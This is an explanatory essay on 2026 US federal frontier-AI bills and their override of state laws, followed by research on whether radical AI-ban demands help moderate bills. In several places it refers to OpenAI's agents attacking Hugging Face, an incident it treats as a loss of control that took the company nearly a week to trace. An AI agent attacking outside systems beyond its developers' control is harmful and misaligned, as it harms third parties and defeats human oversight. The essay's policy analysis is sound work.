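On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They sought comments so they could revise the text before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties".

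The draft's frontier rules resembled SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the largest developers would need an audit twice a year. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards.

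In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal rules. The draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, though that law has little to do with catastrophic risk.

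The draft's override of state laws provoked the most opposition. Brad Carson, the co-founder of Public First and president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI, an advocacy group, had already run advertisements in Trahan's state against a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but did not think it gave enough protection to justify overriding the states.

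Opposition also came from Trahan's own party. On the day of the release, *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), a statement from House Democrats' commission on AI, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Labour unions, consumer groups and industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

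The lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override state laws. Before SB 53, safety advocates could have welcomed almost any federal rule as better than nothing. By June 2026, two states had laws and a bill had passed both houses in Illinois, so a federal law that overrode them could leave advocates worse off.

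### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It kept the rules on frontier models and dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that those sections were included to win votes. The author thought the revision showed seven weeks of real work, so the attack could not have prompted most of it.

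| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Three tiers of developer above 10^26 operations | The most capable models |
| Main duties | Published safety framework; audits | Framework that meets federal minimum rules; yearly audits; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
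| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million a day | The same, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Power to block a release, which the company can challenge in court |
| Effect on state law | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides laws in three areas, with no end date | Overrides state AI laws |

The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by both revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that had trained a model above 10^26 operations, spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned $100 million would have only light duties under SB 53, because its revenue is too low. The FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a framework and hire an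 auditor. This partly addresses the complaint that revenue thresholds leave out small companies with powerful models.

The compute threshold is less flexible because a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise it but not lower it. Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with less computation.

Large developers would have duties similar to those in Illinois, including an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework. However, the framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, which would limit how little companies could promise. Fines would grow the longer a violation lasted. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

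The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also closes the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in the state laws. It counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures anyone, and requires the developer to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents were responsible for the attack, so even this rule might not have produced a quick report.

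### How much risk is acceptable?

Each very large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". It would check whether the company keeps its promises and, unlike an auditor in Illinois, also judge whether the company's precautions are good enough. It would report at least every six months and have access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce benefits worth $300 billion, and there is a 2% chance that it causes a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is

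0.02 × $10 trillion = $200 billion,

so the model passes. An optimistic forecast of benefits could therefore excuse a very large risk. SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" was vaguer, but a court could have applied it to reject a 2% chance of such a disaster.

A failed assessment would not automatically stop a release. The assessor would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The bill sets fines for failing to respond but none specifically for rejecting the advice, though the Under Secretary could write rules requiring some corrections. The assessor would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of deciding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

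ARI doubts that there are enough qualified assessors for such a system. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first, because a private market does not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors from the start, but it does not require a developer to hire one until a year after the first suitable organisation gets its licence, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified.

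### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This is more power than SB 1047 would have given any California official, because the Secretary could act without going to court first and could stop a training run already under way.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company could apply for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order could then last another 90 days, or longer if the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for about four and a half months before the first renewal. It could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could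 go to prison for up to ten years.

These rules would have changed the government's June dispute with Anthropic over export controls. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, say what would end the order and inform Congress within three days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the procedure as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could probably still restrict a model under export law if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

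On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so. Lieu's office linked the bill's timing to OpenAI's disclosure (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

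### The price of a federal standard

The FRONTIER Act would override far fewer kinds of state law than the June draft would. States could not require AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. They could still pass laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own use of AI. California's law on training data would survive unless a court decided that it concerned catastrophic risk.

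The June draft's override would have expired after three years, but this bill's override has no end date. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. The bill's wording is less clear. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a law already in force is not new.

Some of the strongest state measures also fall outside the three areas of disclosure, audits and incident reports. On a literal reading, a state could still pass a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in the RAISE Act's first version, as long as it did not require developers to get approval or an outside assessment first. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too.

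The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, came to support the bill because it left the states more authority, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower override and the audits in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, said he had backed the June draft so that its sponsors could develop a better bill. Publishing that unpopular draft helped them find out what to change.

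*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Carson's group ARI, objects to the override and to the lack of a whistleblower channel, although Trahan's office had promised whistleblower standards in June. The missing channel is a weakness because the public learned of the summer's incidents from the companies and their staff, and an assessor can miss what an employee sees every day.

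On 16 September, safety and consumer groups set out their minimum terms in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Public Citizen and Consumer Reports. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

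In June the sponsors had asked for three years without state laws on AI development, but by September safety groups would accept almost no limits on state laws and wanted a federal law that left stronger ones in place. Companies would gain much less from such a law because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Supporters of a single national rule would then have little reason to vote for it unless they also wanted the safety duties.

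### The Senate draft and two later proposals

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce their own bill within a week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the ten-year ban on state laws; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

The senators' draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which is based on Reuters' reporting. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. These provisions are close to SB 1047's two main ideas, reasonable care and a limit on releases, which eight California members of Congress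 had opposed in 2024. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted companies to work with government experts.

The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the Senate draft was less specific than the House bill. Trahan and Don Beyer also pressed House leaders to act on the day that safety groups sent their letter (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

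A month later, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop the model first and defend its decision afterwards, which would avoid a delay if the danger were imminent. Safety advocates called Anthropic's text weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

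Anthropic therefore asked for less in private than its chief executive asked for in public six weeks later. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have thought that Congress would accept only a weaker bill. A legislator who had seen both texts could reasonably wonder which one the company would lobby for.

Beyer, the only member of Congress to sign the Statement on Superintelligence, then joined the Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy in proposing the SAFE AI Act. They released an outline on 19 November, two weeks after the midterms. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the legislation "sweeping", a word that opponents had used against SB 1047 and that most sponsors of frontier bills have avoided. After the Hugging Face attack and the public warnings from company leaders,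 sponsors from both parties apparently thought the word would help them.

### What Congress enacted

No frontier-model bill had become federal law by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no further action in September. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. For now, federal oversight of new models depends mainly on the voluntary framework under Trump's June order and on older powers such as export controls.

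Narrower provisions have become law through the annual defence bill. The act for fiscal year 2025 stated that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 became law in December 2025. It required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and to develop security requirements for the AI systems it buys. These rules apply to the military and its suppliers, and create no new safety duties for companies that train frontier models for the public.

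Several congressional offices invited the Center for AI Policy to suggest AI safety measures for the 2026 defence and spending bills. The group submitted 15 proposals but closed before Congress finished work on the defence bill.

Even in the defence bill, a narrow measure could fail if it threatened a large company's sales. The Senate's version of the 2026 bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, opposed the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final act.

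## Do large demands help or hurt small ones?

Don Beyer signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and, a year later, helped propose a federal safety bill. Advocates disagree about whether calls for a ban make such bills easier or harder to pass. Some also think modest bills are a mistake.

### What the advocates argue

PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants a worldwide halt to training the most powerful models until it is safe to continue. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue for the group that a movement "may significantly enhance the likelihood of governance efforts succeeding". Campaigners for a pause say the demand is short and hard to misunderstand, while a compute threshold needs explaining. They also expect the demand to shift the Overton window, the range of policies people take seriously,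 so that a bill requiring audits looks like a compromise.

Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), expects large demands to hurt small ones. He fears that a movement would expose expert organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters", especially if the same donors fund both. He also expects a movement's demands to go out of date. One built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now be asking for something unworkable. He thinks senators rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws partly because public opposition looked genuine, and that supporters of the ban could have dismissed that opposition if safety groups had organised it.

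A related worry is that when a group that has called for a pause lobbies for a reporting rule, opponents can quote the earlier call and say the group's real aim is to give up America's lead over China. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53. That would fit this worry, but there is no documented link between the change and the Center's statement on extinction.

Some supporters of a pause object to modest bills. They argue that after a disclosure law passes, voters may believe the danger is under control and politicians may turn to other subjects. Meanwhile, they add, the companies grow richer and better able to resist the next bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave this view some support when it cited New York's RAISE Act as a reason to question the city council's proposals.

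### The radical flank effect

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984 for the way a movement's radical groups change support for its moderate ones. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame the moderates for what the radicals do.

Haines found that white donors in the United States gave more to moderate black civil rights organisations in the 1960s as more radical ones became active. It is hard to tell cause from effect with this kind of evidence, since activists may turn to radical methods because a moderate group is already winning most of the public's attention.

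The campaign against investment in fossil fuels is a closer parallel to the AI statements because its demand was more radical than its methods. From 2012 the activist Bill McKibben and the group 350.org urged universities to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. Few did, but researchers writing in The Conversation examined 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015 and concluded that the campaign had helped milder ideas, such as a carbon tax, gain ground in the debate. The writer Naomi Klein's call to "shred capitalism" had much less influence, so a demand can apparently be too extreme to help. The study looked at news coverage rather than legislation, though, and Congress still has not passed a carbon tax.

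### The Just Stop Oil survey

Social Change Lab looked for a flank effect in November 2022, when the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

That rise could have had other causes, since the survey had no control group and the United Nations climate summit COP27 took place at the same time. The researchers checked individual responses and found that the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most had also warmed most to Friends of the Earth, a result unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published the study in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate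 Organizations*.

The effect was small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. If both figures use the same scales as the averages, awareness explains about

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

of an average rise in support of 0.06 points, or roughly a third. COP27 or chance could explain the rest. The questionnaire may also have sharpened the contrast by asking about both groups together.

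For anyone trying to pass a law, support for the policy matters more than the popularity of a moderate group. The survey found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. Their support fell slightly, though this could easily be chance. There was also a sign of polarisation. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, and more if they felt a strong one. This pattern was clear in people's overall answers but not in how their answers changed during the protests, so the protests may not have caused it.

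### Radical demands and radical tactics

Just Stop Oil is known for blocking roads. The signers of the AI statements made a radical demand peacefully, so the survey's findings may have little bearing on them.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, that varied a group's demands separately from its tactics. In the climate experiment, participants read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. They also read either that its members marched peacefully or that they damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group and rated their support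 for it on a 100-point scale.

| Tactics of Climate Action Today | Support for the moderate group after the 15-year demand | Support for the moderate group after the one-year demand |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful marches | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Property damage and stone-throwing | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about four points, even though they made Climate Action Today itself less popular. The radical demand made no reliable difference. The AI statements fall in the row for peaceful tactics, where the more radical demand added 1.8 points, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other experiment, on animal rights, a radical demand made participants identify somewhat more with the moderate group but did not reliably increase their support for it.

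Other research gives more support to PauseAI's argument. In six survey experiments on American policy questions, adding an extreme proposal to the options made a milder proposal on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. Those experiments compared policies, whereas Simpson and colleagues compared activist groups. A legislator choosing between a ban and an audit rule is also comparing policies, so the six experiments may be the better guide to bills, although none of them concerned AI.

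It is also doubtful that radical tactics help. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which 8,001 people in France read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. Support for climate policies fell further as the protests became more extreme, and a moderate group did not benefit. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, which found that extreme tactics alienated people from the activists but not from the wider movement. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radicals can either help or harm the moderates in their movement, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence.

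The line between a demand and a tactic isn't always clear. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for a cause, and it counts inflammatory rhetoric as one of those tactics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some readers will take that title as a plain statement of the book's argument, and others will find it inflammatory.

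In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, nobody tried to persuade participants that the two groups were one. The researchers warn that opponents who did so could weaken or even reverse the benefit. Leicht makes the same point about AI, doubting that the public would see moderates as clearly separate. The man involved in a violent attack in 2026 had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Posting on a public server did not make him a representative of the group, but opponents can use even a connection as weak as this.

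But some moderates have succeeded without distancing themselves from groups that make larger demands. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, openly supported SB 53, and Newsom still signed the bill.

### Evidence about AI

The most direct test would be to show a demand for an AI ban to a random half of the participants, then ask everyone about a modest bill. No published study seems to have done this.

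The closest evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, so most did not regard a ban as absurd. Because each question offered only two options, the survey could not show whether the presence of a ban made standards more attractive.

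The survey also asked about banning local data centres. Support for a ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. People who worry about false comfort would predict roughly this result, since a moderate option drew support away from a strict one. But the voters who switched may have got what they wanted. The safeguards in the question included safety requirements, protection against extreme risks and help for displaced workers, so those voters might not be satisfied with a disclosure law like SB 53.

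Engagious, a research firm, tested messages on groups of liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as incident reporting, than to "more regulation". Participants supported the specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei impressed liberals but not conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, and many participants were horrified. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but these results suggest that a real incident can persuade people who distrust famous signatories.

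The statements do not seem to have raised public interest much either. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This counts against the idea that large demands work by rousing voters, though such demands could still influence politicians directly.

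ControlAI, a campaign group, has asked British members of Parliament to acknowledge the risk of extinction and support binding rules. Advisers had warned that politicians would not listen to this. By July 2026 more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign, Fortune (2026) reported. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how supporters introduced colleagues to the group, which made each new signature easier to get. In December 2025 some MPs called for a ban on superintelligence.

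This is good evidence that a large demand does not automatically put politicians off. It is weaker evidence that such a demand leads to laws, because politicians risk little by adding their names to a campaign. In March 2026, eleven MPs, including some of the campaign's supporters, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in a catastrophic emergency. There is no sign that it passed.

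The clearest real example of a contrast effect may be the European Parliament members' reply to the pause letter. They promised milder rules, though they might have done so without the letter.

### Another narrow bill or an omnibus

After the veto of SB 1047, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for an omnibus bill combining SB 1047 with measures on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. Such a bill might attract allies with far more members than the AI safety movement has.

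Dean Ball, who later signed the AI employees' letter of 2026, warned against a broad alliance in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), published the day after the bill was vetoed. He conceded that the alliance might work and could be the easiest path, but feared that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause", tied to people who disliked technology in general. He noted that some of the actors who had supported SB 1047 did not believe in catastrophic risk. He also expected a broad alliance to produce rules for every business that used AI. He thought SB 1047 was already too sweeping and that its supporters should split it into smaller proposals on audits, whistleblowers or transparency.

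Legislators mostly took the approach Ball preferred, starting with SB 53. The issue has not become left-wing, at least among voters. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats chose mandatory standards over no regulation. Nobody seems to have introduced the omnibus bill Wiblin described, so its chances are unknown. Colorado's law is weak evidence of how such a bill would fare, because it had no rules for frontier models and gave safety advocates little reason to fight for it.

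A very broad coalition helped defeat the ten-year ban on state laws. Passing a bill is harder than stopping one, because each ally may want its own clause and each clause can bring new opponents. But advocates can seek allies without writing every ally's wishes into the bill, so the choice was less stark than Wiblin and Ball made it sound. The actors' union supported SB 1047 although the bill contained nothing specifically for actors, and consumer groups joined safety groups in their September 2026 letter about federal frontier rules.

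Leicht similarly favours separate groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as young people or artists, so that one group's blunder does less harm to the others. He cites Encode, which has worked on child sexual abuse material as well as AI safety.

### What would count against each view

PauseAI's argument would be hard to defend if people who had just read a demand for a ban were no more willing to support an audit bill. Statements from legislators that they had abandoned a modest bill because of calls for a ban would also weaken it. No such statement is known, though legislators may not give that reason publicly. Opponents of state AI laws have mostly complained that rules differ from state to state, rather than about calls for a ban.

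If Leicht is right, prominent radical demands will make moderate bills harder to pass. But the Illinois House approved mandatory audits unanimously seven months after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, and Beyer, who signed the statement, still found a Republican partner for his bill. These cases are evidence against a large loss of credibility, though they don't rule out a smaller one. Leicht was also mainly worried about an organised mass movement, which is still small in the United States.

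The fear of false comfort is easier to check because it concerns what legislators do after passing a modest law. If it is correct, states with such laws should be slower to adopt stronger ones than similar states without them. California is the first real test. If legislators adopt the stricter rules that Newsom's administration recommended in November 2026, SB 53 did not exhaust the state's willingness to act. If they refuse and say that SB 53 is enough, that will be strong evidence for the fear. The attack on Hugging Face complicates the test because it may have created demand for stronger rules that SB 53 would otherwise have reduced.
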